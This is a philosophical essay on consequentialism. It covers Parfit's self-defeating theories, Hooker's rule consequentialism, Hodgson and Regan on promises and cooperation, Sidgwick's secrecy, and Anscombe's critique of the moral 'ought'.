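In one hypothetical case, two parents cannot communicate, and each has a child who is about to break a wrist and a leg. Each parent has time to prevent only one injury, either his own child's broken wrist or the other child's broken leg. Whatever the other parent does, each protects his own child better by saving the wrist. But if both do this, each child breaks a leg, whereas each would have broken only a wrist if both parents had helped the other's child.

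Parfit calls a theory *directly collectively self-defeating* when it is certain that, if everyone in a group successfully follows it, the aims it gives each person will be achieved less well than if no one had. Ordinary morality gave each parent the aim of protecting his own child, and both children ended up worse off because both parents pursued that aim successfully.

Consequentialism cannot defeat itself in this way, because it gives everyone the same aim. Suppose a group of people together produce the best outcome they can. None of them could have improved it by acting differently, so they have achieved act consequentialism's aim without any of them disobeying it. Chappell, in *Parfit's Ethics*, considers this perhaps one of the most interesting results of Parfit's early work, since critics usually accuse consequentialists of holding a self-defeating theory.

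But people can all follow consequentialism and still miss the best outcome. For example, two surgeons who can only operate together might be able to save nine people at one hospital or three at another. Each guesses that the other has gone to the second hospital, so they meet there and save three. Neither could have saved anyone by going to the first hospital alone, so both acted rightly by the act consequentialist's standard. The traders who both kept their goods differ because either could have raised the total from 2 to 8 by sending, so neither followed consequentialism successfully. But that doesn't help two people who were trying to follow it and guessed wrong.

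Parfit proposes a modest revision of ordinary morality. Where special duties are self-defeating, everyone should ideally do whatever best achieves the aims that those duties give each person. The two parents would then save each other's children, each for the sake of his own. The argument does not show that parents should love all children equally. An egoist can reject even this modest revision, because egoism is a theory of what is rational for each person and need not produce good results for groups. Defenders of ordinary morality will find the revision harder to reject if they think of morality as a code for people to share.

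### Mill's almanac and Hare's archangel

The traders' trouble began when each tried to work out the best act for himself. Berkeley warned that people cannot foresee all the consequences of their acts, and philosophers have since added other reasons not to calculate case by case. Finding out the facts can take more effort than the decision is worth. People also make mistakes in their own favour. In *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*, Hooker notes that most people believe the political party that would benefit them most would also be best for the country. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on *Rule Consequentialism* (2003), no serious philosopher now recommends calculating the consequences of every act.

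Mill's critics complained that people have no time to work out an action's effects on general happiness before acting. In *Utilitarianism* (1861) he replied that one might as well say nobody can live as a Christian, because there is no time to read the Old and New Testaments before every act. People have had the whole of history to learn which kinds of action do harm. Mill called the resulting rules, such as those against murder and theft, secondary principles, and compared them to the nautical almanac, which sailors take to sea already calculated. He thought the accepted rules were "by no means of divine right" and expected people to keep improving them.

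Mill also said that people need to go back to the principle of happiness itself only when secondary principles conflict. This makes the rules fairly firm, but if the parcels contain medicine that the trader's neighbours need, he can say that keeping his word conflicts with helping the sick.

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare developed Mill's idea into a two-level view in *Moral Thinking* (1981). At what he called the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles they learned as children, and feel guilty if they break them. At the critical level, they ask which principles it would be best to have, and what to do when two of them conflict. Hare imagined an archangel with perfect knowledge and no bias, who could work out the best act every time and would not need simple principles. Human beings are partly like the archangel, but they are ignorant, hurried and good at deceiving themselves.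 Hare therefore thought they should mostly stick to their principles, especially when tempted to make an exception.

A trader raised by Hare would send his goods without calculating. But Hare still judged acts by their consequences, so if cheating really would have raised the total to 8, the honest trader acted wrongly. In the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Rule Consequentialism*, Hooker uses this point to object to a thoroughgoing form of the two-level view, on which people should judge blame by its consequences too. It could then be right to blame the trader for following the rule that consequentialists had taught him.

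Part of this is familiar from medicine. A doctor who follows the best guidelines will sometimes prescribe a drug that harms the patient. It was the wrong drug, but she decided in the right way and deserves no blame. The comparison fails when the person can see at the time that following the rule will lead to a worse result. A doctor who could see this would prescribe a different drug, whereas Hare wanted the trader to be very reluctant to break the rule.

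### Hooker's code

Hooker avoids this gap by making rules part of the standard of right and wrong. In *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), he holds that an act is wrong if and only if the best code of rules forbids it. The best code is the one "whose internalization by the overwhelming majority of everyone everywhere in each new generation" would have the highest expected value (quoted in Driver's 2002 review). Hooker measures that value in well-being, with some priority for the worst off, and includes all the burdens of getting people to internalize the code. If two or more codes tie for best, the one closest to conventional morality determines which acts are wrong.

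Besides obeying a rule, people who have internalized it feel guilty when they break it and expect others to keep it. These attitudes have effects of their own. Hooker's main example is strict impartiality. Parents might learn to care about every stranger as much as about their own children, but perhaps only by caring less about their children. A world of people with weak feelings for everyone would be a bad result even if they all behaved perfectly.

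He refers to expected value because nobody deserves blame for breaking a rule whose benefits no one could have foreseen. To find a code's expected value, one multiplies the value of each possible result by its probability and adds the products.

Hooker refers to new generations so that old prejudices cannot count against a good code. Adults who grew up despising other religions would find it painful to learn a code of religious toleration. In his view, this is no reason to rank the code lower, so he counts only the burden of teaching it to children who have not yet learned another one. Critics ask who would teach them, since nobody has internalized the ideal code yet and people with a different upbringing would have trouble passing it on.

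The phrase "overwhelming majority" leaves room for wrongdoers. If everyone kept the rules, rules about punishment would be pointless, and a code designed for such a world would be useless in this one. Hooker suggests about 90 per cent and admits that the exact number is arbitrary.

Giving priority to the worst off can change which code is best. Suppose that under one code 10,000 people have a well-being of 1 each and 100,000 have 10 each, for a total of 1,010,000. Under a second code, the 10,000 have 8 each and the 100,000 have 9 each, for a total of 980,000. A utilitarian has to prefer the first code. If the well-being of the worst-off group counts double, the second code scores higher, by 1,060,000 to 1,020,000. Hooker adopted this priority with some hesitation, because it means giving up strict impartiality.

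The burden of teaching a code matters just as much. Suppose that a simple code, such as "Keep your promises unless you must break one to prevent a disaster", would be worth 100 if everyone kept it. Only 90 per cent of people do, and the burden of teaching it is 10. If the benefits are proportional to the number of people who keep it, the code is worth 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80. A more detailed code has forty sensible exceptions and would be worth 120 if everyone kept it. But people forget some exceptions and stretch others, so only 60 per cent keep it, and the burden of teaching it is 25. It is therefore worth 0.6 × 120 − 25 = 47, much less than the simple code.

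A newer version of rule consequentialism ranks codes by the expected results of teaching them, so it allows the two codes to have different numbers of followers. Hooker's formula assumes that the overwhelming majority internalize whichever code is being assessed, and counts the cost of getting them to do so. If 90 per cent of people kept the finer code, it would be worth 108 before costs, so it would beat the simple code if teaching it that widely cost less than 28. This looks unlikely, since reaching 60 per cent already costs 25. But the cost is a question of fact, and better schools could lower it.

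### Promises, lies, property and strangers

Like lenders, anyone who relies on a promise needs a rule that the other person cannot set aside whenever he thinks this would do more good. The best code therefore probably contains a firm rule, with a few simple exceptions for cases such as promises made under threat. It would require the trader to send his goods even when cheating would raise the total from 6 to 8, unless this difference amounted to a disaster. (Whether people could trust each other's promises without such a rule, if they all judged each act by its consequences, is a separate and disputed question.)

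The case for honesty is similar. Patients who expect doctors to lie whenever a lie seems kind can't rely on good news. The code would still let someone lie to a murderer who asks where his victim is hiding. Some consequentialists instead count false belief as bad in itself, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on consequentialism explains. A lie then has one bad effect even if it hurts nobody. In *On What Matters*, Parfit considered going further and counting acts of deceit and promise-breaking as bad in themselves. Hooker (2021), in *Parfit's final arguments in normative ethics*, objects that a theory with a long list of such assumptions explains less than one that gets the same results from a single principle. This seems right, because listing deceit among the bad things doesn't explain what is wrong with it.

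A rule against theft gives people a reason to plant crops and repair houses, but it does not settle who should own what. A first coat does a person far more good than a tenth, which is a reason to move wealth from rich to poor. But people also tend to produce more when they can keep some of what they produce, which is a reason to leave some inequality alone. The best code would presumably forbid theft and require taxes, at rates that depend on the evidence. Under this code, the landlords who kept most of the grain and hired soldiers could not defend themselves by saying that the soldiers had kept the peace. The peasants' hunger would count against any rule that allowed it, though only because Hooker's formula includes everyone from the start.

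Hooker's code also requires people to help strangers, including those who will never be able to return the help. People must help those in greater need even if their sacrifices over a lifetime add up to a significant one. Since Hooker counts the total sacrifice, someone who has already given a great deal may refuse even a very small further request. A stricter rule would do more good for those who received help. But small children mostly want things for themselves, and Hooker thinks the burden of bringing them all up to make enormous sacrifices would outweigh the benefits.

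Driver tests this with the case of Molly, who could save hundreds of children from blindness by giving her whole fortune to Oxfam. The rule about aid seems to allow Molly to keep her money. But Hooker's code also requires people to prevent disasters, and hundreds of children going blind looks like one. Driver points out that the two rules are consistent only if "disaster" has the right meaning. According to Hooker's encyclopedia entry, Woollard (2022) argues in *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions* that the vagueness of the disaster rule does not weaken the theory.

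The vagueness is still a problem for people who want guidance. A religious tithe avoids it by specifying a fixed percentage. Rule consequentialists could do the same, since such a rule is easy to teach and hard to fudge, and they would have to choose the percentage by estimating its effects.

### Too many exceptions or too few

The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart asked why anyone who cares about people's well-being would keep a rule when they know that breaking it would do more good. He called keeping the rule in such cases "rule worship." This criticism is awkward for a theory that might replace religion, because it suggests that rule consequentialists have only replaced religious obedience with obedience to rules.

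In *Forms and Limits of Utilitarianism* (1965), the philosopher David Lyons raised the opposite problem. If stealing would do more good in a particular case, a rule against stealing that makes an exception for that case has better results than one that doesn't. The same is true of every other such case, so it seems a rule consequentialist should add all the exceptions. The code would then require exactly what act consequentialists require, which would make it pointless. In Smart's shorter version of this objection, the best code contains only the rule "Maximise the good".

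Rule consequentialists therefore seemed to have to either add exceptions until their theory collapsed into act consequentialism or refuse to add them for no good reason. Hooker reports that most philosophers thought this problem was fatal to the theory from about the mid-1960s to the mid-1990s.

He answers that the collapse objection compares the results of complying with different rules, whereas he ranks codes by the results of internalizing them. People cannot learn an endless list of exceptions, and each new exception gives them another excuse to break the rule when it suits them. Everyone else knows this and trusts them less. "Maximise the good" is short enough to learn, but as the only rule it would do even more damage, because people would expect anyone known to accept it to steal or kill whenever this seemed to do the most good. These replies are convincing. The finer code in the worked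 example was a step towards Lyons's code, and it already had worse results than the simpler one.

Hooker relies on the rule about disasters to answer the charge of rule worship. You may take his car without permission if you need it to reach a nuclear power station and prevent a meltdown. The rule applies only when a great deal is at stake, so it does not bring back all the other exceptions. He argues that if two outcomes differ only slightly, either both are disasters or neither is.

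Sometimes a person can see that breaking a rule would do a fair amount of good, though it would not prevent a disaster. Critics say that keeping the rule in such cases is incoherent, because the point of having it was to do good. Hooker replies that rule consequentialism claims only that people should select rules by their consequences and that these rules determine which acts are wrong. Neither claim implies that people must always maximise the good. Someone can accept both because she most wants to act in ways she can justify impartially. Rajczi, in *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism*, judges that this reply defeats the most common forms of the objection.

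This reply does not help someone who becomes a rule consequentialist because he thinks only results matter. He still has no good reason to follow a rule when he knows that doing so will make things worse. Hooker concedes that his defence works less well for such people, and he prefers a different argument for the theory. He thinks rule consequentialism explains people's firmest moral convictions, such as the wrongness of torturing people for fun, better than its rivals do.

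But then the convictions support the theory, and Nietzsche would ask where secular people got them. Hooker could fairly answer that the conviction about torture is more secure than any theory of its origins. That answer is much weaker on questions where people disagree, such as how much they owe to strangers. On those questions, a secular moralist who follows Hooker may only be organizing what he already believed.

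Driver doubts that Hooker's theory has much advantage over sophisticated act consequentialism, whose followers can also use rules of thumb and make room for love and friendship. She thinks Hooker's theory will appeal most to people who feel that some acts are simply wrong, rather than wrong only in normal circumstances.

### Parfit's mountain

Parfit moved towards rule consequentialism. Act consequentialism is the main moral theory in *Reasons and Persons*, where he explained the wrongness of overfishing partly by the total harm each fisherman does. By the last volume of *On What Matters* (2017), he preferred a different explanation for such cases, including pollution. One driver's exhaust fumes may have no noticeable effect. Parfit concluded that the driver acts wrongly because the best rules would condemn what he does, whatever effect his own fumes have.

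Parfit had argued earlier that followers of Kant and contractualists should accept the same rules. In Hooker's reconstruction, the argument starts from a revised version of Kant's principle, that everyone should follow the rules that everyone could rationally will everyone to accept. People choosing rules have some reason to favour themselves and their families. But they are choosing for everybody, everywhere, in all future generations, and the effects on all those people are enormous. Parfit concluded that everyone therefore has sufficient reason to choose the rules that rule consequentialists want, those that would make things go best, and that no other rules pass the test.

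The contractualist T. M. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. He allows people to object to a principle only on behalf of single individuals, so many small burdens on different people cannot add up to outweigh one large burden. Parfit had to remove this restriction to make Scanlon's theory agree with the other theories. This is a large concession to ask for, since the restriction is a main reason people who dislike utilitarianism are drawn to Scanlon's view.

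Parfit described the three groups as climbing the same mountain from different sides. Hooker is less impressed by their agreement, because philosophers revise their theories to fit their intuitions about particular cases, and they share many of these intuitions. He adds that Parfit should have included ordinary morality and perhaps the best form of virtue ethics, which would make five theories.

The agreement could be useful even if it does not show that the rules are true. Parents and teachers who disagree about the foundations of morality could teach children the same rules about lying and stealing, and some religious believers could join them. One of the arguments for rule consequentialism in *Rule-consequentialism's essence and rationale* (Hooker 2026) draws on divine command theory, the view that acts are obligatory because God commands them. Berkeley reasoned along similar lines in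 1712.

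## Can people who judge by consequences rely on each other's promises?

Rule consequentialists want a firm rule about promises partly because they doubt that anyone would trust people who decided case by case. Act consequentialists can reply that breaking a promise nearly always does harm, so they would nearly always keep theirs. In *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967), D. H. Hodgson argued that this reply fails even for people who never miscalculate and never favour themselves. In a group whose members all knew one another to be perfectly rational act consequentialists, he thought, no one could make a useful promise.

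### Hodgson's circle

Suppose Ruth promises to drive Tom to the airport on Friday. If Tom counts on her, he won't book a taxi, and he will miss his flight if she stays at home. If he doesn't count on her, he will book a taxi, and her drive across town will be wasted. Hodgson's argument, adapted here from *Summary* (2015), a teaching handout on the debate, goes as follows.

1. Ruth will go to Tom's house only if going has the best consequences.
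2. Going has the best consequences only if Tom is counting on her.
3. So Ruth will go only if she believes that Tom is counting on her.
4. Tom knows this, so he will count on her only if he thinks she believes that he is counting on her.
5. Neither of them has any other evidence about what the other expects, so neither belief can get started.
6. So the promise gives Tom no reason to expect Ruth, and he books a taxi.
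7. Everyone else is in the same position, so nobody can make a useful promise.

Hodgson argued in the same way that these people could not rely on each other to tell the truth. He concluded that following the act consequentialist principle would probably have worse results than following more specific moral rules. If so, people who accepted the principle would have a reason not to live by it, though this would not make it false, as the handout points out.

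David Lewis and Peter Singer both replied in 1972, rejecting step 5, the claim that Ruth and Tom have nothing else to go on. In an abstract on PhilArchive, Lewis says Hodgson tacitly assumes that his utilitarians know only what he has stipulated about them. But Tom might also know that people who promise lifts usually turn up. He would then expect Ruth, and she would go because she knew he expected her. Act consequentialists can know such things, and once they do, their expectations support each other.

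Singer tried to show that utilitarians could start trusting each other without any such history. Suppose a stranger asks which of five buses goes to the station, and is as likely to disbelieve the answer as to believe it. If he hears the truth, he has a one-in-two chance of catching the right bus. If he hears a lie, he has to disbelieve it and then guess correctly among the other four, which gives him a one-in-eight chance. A utilitarian therefore has a slight reason to tell the truth. The stranger knows this and becomes a little more inclined to believe the answer, and trust grows from there. The handout's objection is that this doesn't work for yes-or-no questions. If someone asks whether there is a late train on Mondays, disbelieving a lie leads him to the truth, so lying and truth-telling do equally well.

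Singer also thought utilitarians would keep promises to build up a useful practice. Hodgson had already answered that people who trained themselves in this habit would sometimes keep a promise when breaking it was better, and would to that extent have given up act consequentialism. That answer is weak against a two-level view like Hare's, in which people form the habit because it has good results but still judge each act by its own results.

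Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, thinks these replies refute Hodgson but prove less than they seem to. Singer assumes that the stranger will take the answer as either true or false, when he might ignore it. In a similar example from J. L. Mackie, two people are about to collide on the pavement and one calls out "Go to your left!" Mackie thought the other would obey, because both want to get past. Regan replies that in a world where nobody yet used speech to communicate, the other person could more reasonably suppose that the caller was enjoying the sensation in his throat. So act consequentialists can rely on promises where people already have the habit of keeping them, but their principle does not guarantee that they will ever acquire the habit.

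Adrian Piper goes further in *Classical Utilitarianism and the Free Rider*, arguing that Lewis begs the question by letting his utilitarians use precedents. She thinks no precedent could arise if everyone knew that utility was the only rule anybody followed. She may be right about such a society, but nobody has ever lived in one. Children learn to keep promises years before they hear of utilitarianism, and people who gave up religion for consequentialism would keep the habit.

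### Ruth's arithmetic

Liberman (2020), in *Consequentialism and Promises*, agrees that an existing convention gets people out of the circle, but points out that it explains only why Tom expects Ruth, not why Ruth should go if something better comes up. In the standard example, given by the philosopher W. D. Ross in 1930, keeping a promise would produce 1,000 units of good for the person who received it, and breaking it would produce 1,001 for somebody else, even after counting the disappointment and the damage to the practice of promising. An act consequentialist has to break the promise. Ross thought it would take a much bigger difference to justify that, and most people would agree.

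Liberman adds a more ordinary case. Alyssa, stuck for hours on a grounded plane, promises the stranger beside her that she will write a one-star review of the airline. He will never find out whether she did, one more bad review will change nothing, and writing it will take her a few irritating minutes. Liberman thinks Alyssa has at least a weak duty to write it, which an act consequentialist cannot explain. Singer's general answer to such examples is that someone more confident of utilitarianism than of ordinary moral convictions will give up the convictions.

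Ross's case is the more serious one for trust, and how serious it is depends on who is relying on the promise. If Tom is a utilitarian too, he would not want Ruth to come when she could do more good elsewhere, even after counting his missed flight. Mackie concluded in 1973, according to his abstract, that promising would have only a limited role in an act utilitarian society, because promises normally help people with different purposes reach a compromise. Utilitarians all have the same purpose. They would still need to plan, but they could use forecasts for that. Singer suggested that a utilitarian's promise is roughly a forecast: "I expect to come, because I now think it will be best."

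A forecast is less useful to Tom than a promise because he has to trust Ruth's judgment of the consequences as well as her goodwill. She may exaggerate the good she could do elsewhere, or forget that Tom's sister is waiting for him at his destination. With an ordinary promise, he doesn't have to wonder about any of this. Most people who rely on promises also aren't utilitarians, so a lender, for example, would still want his money back even if the borrower had found a better use for it.

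### Whiff and Poof

In Regan's own example, two people, Whiff and Poof, each have a button, and neither can affect what the other does. The example has no promises at first, and neither person is tempted to cheat. The table gives the total good that results from their choices.

| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff does not push | 0 | 6 |

If both push, the total is 10, and either of them would have reduced it to 0 by not pushing, so both have acted rightly by the act consequentialist's standard. If neither pushes, the total is 6, and either of them would have reduced it to 0 by pushing alone. Both have therefore acted rightly in this case too, like the two surgeons who met at the wrong hospital, even though the total is 4 less than it could have been.

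It seems obvious that both should push, and Regan agrees, but he denies that act consequentialism makes it obvious, since it requires Whiff not to push whenever Poof doesn't. Perhaps Whiff should assume that Poof is equally likely to push or not, but this leads both to push only because of the particular numbers. Pushing has an expected value of ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, and not pushing has one of ½ × 0 + ½ × 6 = 3, so Whiff pushes, and Poof reasons likewise. If the total were 5 instead of 0 when Whiff alone pushes, Whiff would expect 7.5 from pushing and 3 from not pushing, so he would push. Poof would expect 5 from pushing and 5.5 from not pushing, so he wouldn't. The total would be 5, which is worse than the 6 they would get if neither pushed.

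Suppose Whiff and Poof can talk beforehand and promise each other to push. If both keep the promise, both act rightly. If Poof breaks it, Whiff will get 0 by keeping it and 6 by breaking it, so he ought to break it too, and then both have again acted rightly. The promise helps only if it makes each of them expect the other to push, which depends on whether people around them generally keep promises. If people do, breaking a promise may damage a useful practice, which is a further reason to keep it. But keeping a single promise would not start the practice where it doesn't already exist. Regan complains that act consequentialists have to treat the general habit of keeping promises as a lucky accident, when a good consequentialist theory would guarantee it.

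The same difficulty arises in large groups. Regan discusses a country of 1,000 people under a tyrant whose police kill anyone caught organizing. At least 500 people must rise together to overthrow him, and any smaller group would die for nothing. When nobody rises, nobody has acted wrongly, because nobody could have succeeded alone. The philosopher Jan Narveson suggested that someone should start the uprising by running through the streets with a gun. Regan replies that this would work only if 499 others took it as a signal to rise, and that the utilitarian principle gives no reason to think they would.

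### Regan's five steps

Regan's remedy, which he calls co-operative utilitarianism, changes what the theory asks of each person. Act consequentialism tells people which act to choose. Regan also tells them how to go about choosing it:

1. Be ready to join with others in producing the best results.
2. Find out who else is ready and able to do so.
3. Find out how everybody else is behaving, or would behave in response.
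4. Work out the best plan for the co-operators, given what the others will do.
5. Do your part in that plan.

If Whiff and Poof both follow these steps successfully, each recognises the other as a co-operator. Their best joint plan is to push, so they do and get 10. If Poof is asleep or refuses to co-operate, Whiff finds that he has no one to co-operate with and doesn't push. Regan calls this co-operating with the empty class. In the tyrant case, 600 co-operators who recognised each other would revolt, while 400 would stay at home unless they could recruit another hundred.

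Regan calls a theory *adaptable* if the people who satisfy it, however many there are, always produce the best results they can as a group, given what everyone else does. Act consequentialism guarantees this for each person separately, but not for groups. A theory that tells people to do their part in the best plan for everybody guarantees it only when everybody does their part. Regan proved that no theory that only specifies which act to do can be adaptable, so his own theory also specifies how to decide.

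The method requires people to know a great deal about each other. Whiff has to know that Poof is willing to cooperate, that Poof understands the buttons, and that Poof has correctly identified Whiff as someone who is willing, understands the buttons and has correctly identified Poof, and so on. Regan spends much of the book showing that this requirement need not be circular or endless. Whiff does not have to know in advance which button Poof will push, only that Poof will act on his own conclusion about the best plan.

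Even so, Regan's guarantee covers only people who follow the steps successfully. If Whiff and Poof are both willing to co-operate but each thinks the other isn't, they will leave their buttons alone and get 6, and Regan has to say that they failed to follow his theory. That is logically sound, but it is little help to a lender who doesn't know which borrowers are willing. Locke's believers could at least show their willingness by taking an oath. Co-operative utilitarians would need an equivalent, and would have to be fairly open with each other about how they make decisions.

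### Sidgwick's secret

Henry Sidgwick thought that utilitarians would sometimes do better to act in secret. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he considered someone who could do good by breaking an accepted moral rule. Among enlightened utilitarians, a good reason for one person to break it would hold for everyone in the same position, so they would add the exception to the rule. But most people are not enlightened utilitarians, and if they see others break a useful rule for subtle reasons, they may start to break it for bad ones. The act might then be right only if it stayed secret. Sidgwick added that this opinion should also "be kept comparatively secret".

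Piper's *Utility, Publicity and Manipulation* (1978) describes the life of a utilitarian who secretly exempts himself from rules when he thinks it useful. A friend who knew he was a utilitarian, and knew roughly what he thought useful, could work out when he would do this. He would therefore have to avoid close friendships or hide his principles from his friends. He also could not do much to bring about a society of enlightened utilitarians, since he has reason not to spread the doctrine.

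Piper also imagines a society in which everyone is a utilitarian but nobody knows that the others are. Life goes smoothly because each person follows the common rules, believing that the others accept them. Someone who discovered the truth might well decide to say nothing. If it came out that nobody had believed in the rules, people would no longer know what to expect of each other, and Piper thinks they would be caught in Hodgson's circle.

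Bernard Williams called this arrangement "Government House" utilitarianism, after the residences of British colonial governors. A few people know the real standard and manage everyone else, who follow the rules without knowing what they are for. Williams thought that Hare's two-level view put the same division inside a single person. Someone who is loyal to his friends does not see his loyalty as a device for producing good results, and seeing it that way would change his attitude to them.

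Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended Sidgwick in *Secrecy in Consequentialism* (2010). They accept that it can be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly or to recommend in public. In their view, this also explains how people can reasonably accept consequentialism while disapproving of some of what it implies. Disapproving of liars, for example, is a useful habit even if a few lies are justified.

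Singer's advice on charity shows that a public rule can differ from the real standard without secrecy. In *The Life You Can Save* (2009), he asks comfortable people to give a modest share of their income because he expects this to raise more money than asking for the much larger share he thinks they ought to give. He explains this in the book, and the recommendation still works even though readers know the reason for it.

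Secret exceptions to promises only work if the people relying on the promises don't know about them. A lender who learned that borrowers believed in such exceptions would have less reason to trust any of them, including those who always paid. Berkeley objected to rules that nobody else can see, and Sidgwick's utilitarian hides his on purpose. De Lazari-Radek and Singer could reply that if secret exceptions do this much harm, consequentialists should hardly ever make them. That is true, and it gives a consequentialist society a good reason to teach that secret exceptions are wrong. But the teachers would still believe that a few were right, and admitting this would undermine what they taught.

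Rule consequentialists can answer the question honestly. Hooker's code is meant for nearly everyone to learn, so a secret exception that it does not allow is wrong. Governments may also have less trouble with secrecy than private people. In *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy*, Goodin argues that utilitarianism's impersonal calculation makes it a poor guide to personal conduct but a suitable one for public officials. Officials do much of their work through published laws and budgets, and a published law cannot easily contain a secret exception.

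### As if rights were basic

Some consequentialists have looked for a way to be reliable without giving up their standard or hiding it. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, began to say that the movement needed more deontology. Deontologists hold that some acts, such as breaking promises or violating rights, are wrong for reasons other than their results. Richard Chappell thinks this call for more deontology confuses a rule with its justification. He strongly endorses the rule that people should not violate rights even when they think it would be for the best, but his reason is that people who follow it can expect better results than people who trust their own calculations.

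Chappell compares three ways of living by such a rule. He prefers prudent two-level consequentialism, in which a person keeps the rule and openly justifies it by its results. A second way, which he calls *deontic fictionalism*, is to act and talk as if rights were basic while believing that they are not. He compares this to some Christian philosophers who do not think their religion is literally true but take part in its rituals and affirm its dogmas, with an unspoken "according to the fiction". The third is to persuade oneself or others that deontology is true, for the sake of the good results. Chappell sees no practical reason to choose this, since the fiction would serve the same purpose without a false belief.

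The prudent consequentialist is the most honest of the three. If asked whether he would ever break a promise, he can say that he can imagine cases that would justify it but does not trust himself to recognise them. His weakness is that he knows the rule is only a means, so when a great deal seems to be at stake, he may decide that he is facing one of those cases. Chappell would answer that someone who really understands why such calculations go wrong will distrust this one too. That is probably true of careful people most of the time.

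A fictionalist may find it easier to stick to the rule because he doesn't keep reconsidering its justification. But when he says "It would be wrong to break my promise", the other person takes him literally. Chappell suggests that this may mislead people less than the literal truth, since many of them hear "Rights matter because of their results" as "I'll violate yours when it suits me." Even so, a lender who learned of the unspoken qualification might feel that he should have been told. Someone who sincerely believes that breaking promises is wrong in itself is easier to trust than a fictionalist. Yet nobody can adopt that belief just because it would be useful, and raising others to hold it while privately thinking it false is a form of Government House utilitarianism.

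Another possibility is to allow no exceptions. Some consequentialists now argue for treating a few rules, such as those against fraud and political violence, as absolute in practice. They can reason as follows. Suppose a person is convinced a hundred times that breaking a promise would be for the best, and is right ten times. Breaking the promise gains 100 units of good when he is right and loses 50 when he is wrong. If he always acts on his convictions, he gains 10 × 100 = 1,000 units and loses 90 × 50 = 4,500, so he would do better never to break a promise. Acting on his own judgement would do more good than harm only if he were right more than a third of the time.

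But if one of the ten justified cases would save a city and is worth 100,000, the absolute rule does more harm than it prevents. Its defenders can reply that people who think they are saving a city are wrong even more often than usual, and history gives this some support. Their critics point out that exceptions tend to return. "Never use force" becomes "Never use force first", then "Never use force first unless an attack is certain", and soon the rule is as complicated as the calculation it replaced.

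A lender would most like a borrower to follow an absolute rule. Berkeley could offer one because he believed that the afterlife would make up for any loss from following it. A consequentialist can adopt one only as a policy, on the grounds that it is more reliable than his own judgement. He can truthfully tell the lender this, but the lender must then decide whether the borrower will still believe it when the money is due.

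## Can a duty bind if nobody commands it?

A borrower may know that the best rules require him to repay a loan, and that his lender is counting on the money, and still ask why he has to pay. Paley thought the only final answer was that God commands it and enforces the command with heaven and hell. Secular consequentialists can't give that answer. Elizabeth Anscombe, who coined the term "consequentialism", thought that people who no longer believe in a divine lawgiver should stop talking about moral duty.

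### A verdict without a judge

In *Modern Moral Philosophy*, Anscombe (1958) accepted most uses of the word "ought". A machine ought to have oil because it runs badly without it. If a grocer delivers potatoes and sends a bill, the customer owes him money, and this is as much a fact as the delivery. A customer who never pays is a bilker, and bilking is a kind of injustice. She objected only to what people add when they say, with special emphasis, that he *morally* ought to pay.

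1. The emphatic "ought" implies a verdict on an action, like a court's "guilty" or "not guilty".
2. A verdict needs a law and a judge.
3. Christians believed in both, and over many centuries "ought" took on the sense of "God's law requires it", which it did not have for Aristotle.
4. Modern moral philosophers have mostly dropped the lawgiver and kept the word.
5. So the word still affects people, but it no longer expresses a thought.

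She compared this to a country that had abolished and forgotten its criminal courts, but where people still felt something special when they called an act "criminal". She thought the moral "ought" had likewise become "a word of mere mesmeric force".

Anscombe was a Catholic, but she advised unbelievers to do ethics as Aristotle had, without asking them to convert. She wanted them to say "unjust" or "untruthful" instead of "wrong". She thought the secular substitutes for a lawgiver all failed. She argued that a society's norms can be vile, and that Kant's idea of legislating for oneself is like calling every decision a vote that passes by one to nil. She also objected that taking laws from nature might lead people to eat the weak, and that nobody can enter a social contract without knowing it.

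Lowder (2025), in *Is Divine Law Indispensable to Moral Obligation?*, raises eight objections to her argument. Some challenge its intelligibility, some its consistency, and some the likelihood of its claims. He adds that her own remedy has the defects she found in secular ethics. In the draft he submitted to the journal, he argued that an obligation can carry a sanction without a judge, because someone who could save a baby from torture by lifting a finger, and did not, would feel overwhelming guilt. A reviewer doubted that guilt counts as a penalty. A more serious problem is that people feel guilty because they think they have done wrong, so the guilt can't be what makes the act wrong. Even someone who would feel no guilt is obliged to save the baby.

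The historical part of her argument looks weaker. Irwin (2023), in *The Philosophy and History of the Moral 'Ought'*, points out that medieval Christians did not equate what people ought to do with what God's law obliges them to do. Aquinas distinguished what the law compels a person to give from what he owes out of the rightness of virtue. Suárez wrote that God's law adds a special obligation to an existing duty. An atheist who says "ought" may mean what these medieval Christians meant. Irwin also notes that if the word did mean "God's law requires it", an atheist's moral claims would be false, not meaningless.

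Some people object that believers are no better off, since they must first judge that they ought to obey God. Anscombe thought this was like asking for a verdict on whether to accept verdicts. But people do ask whether a judge has jurisdiction, and the robber in the discussion of Paley had none. A theist therefore needs to explain what gives God jurisdiction.

### A loving commander

In *Finite and Infinite Goods* (1999), Robert Adams, the best-known recent defender of divine command theory, separates goodness from duty. By goodness he means excellence, which *A Platonic kind-based account of goodness* describes as the quality of whatever is worthy of love or admiration. God is the supreme Good, and other things are good by resembling him. Duty comes from God's commands. Adams thinks duties are social, because a person with a duty owes something to somebody who can demand it and fairly complain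 if he doesn't get it. Human beings make demands too, but some of these are vicious, so he looks to a God who loves the people he commands. On this view, neither a cruel god's orders nor the robber's would bind anybody.

Adams's theory explains how an act can be good without being a duty. Giving a stranger a kidney is admirable, but most people think nobody has to do it, and Adams can say that God has not commanded it. Act consequentialists have trouble explaining such cases because they require whatever act is best. Rule consequentialists can say that an act is a duty only if the best moral code requires it.

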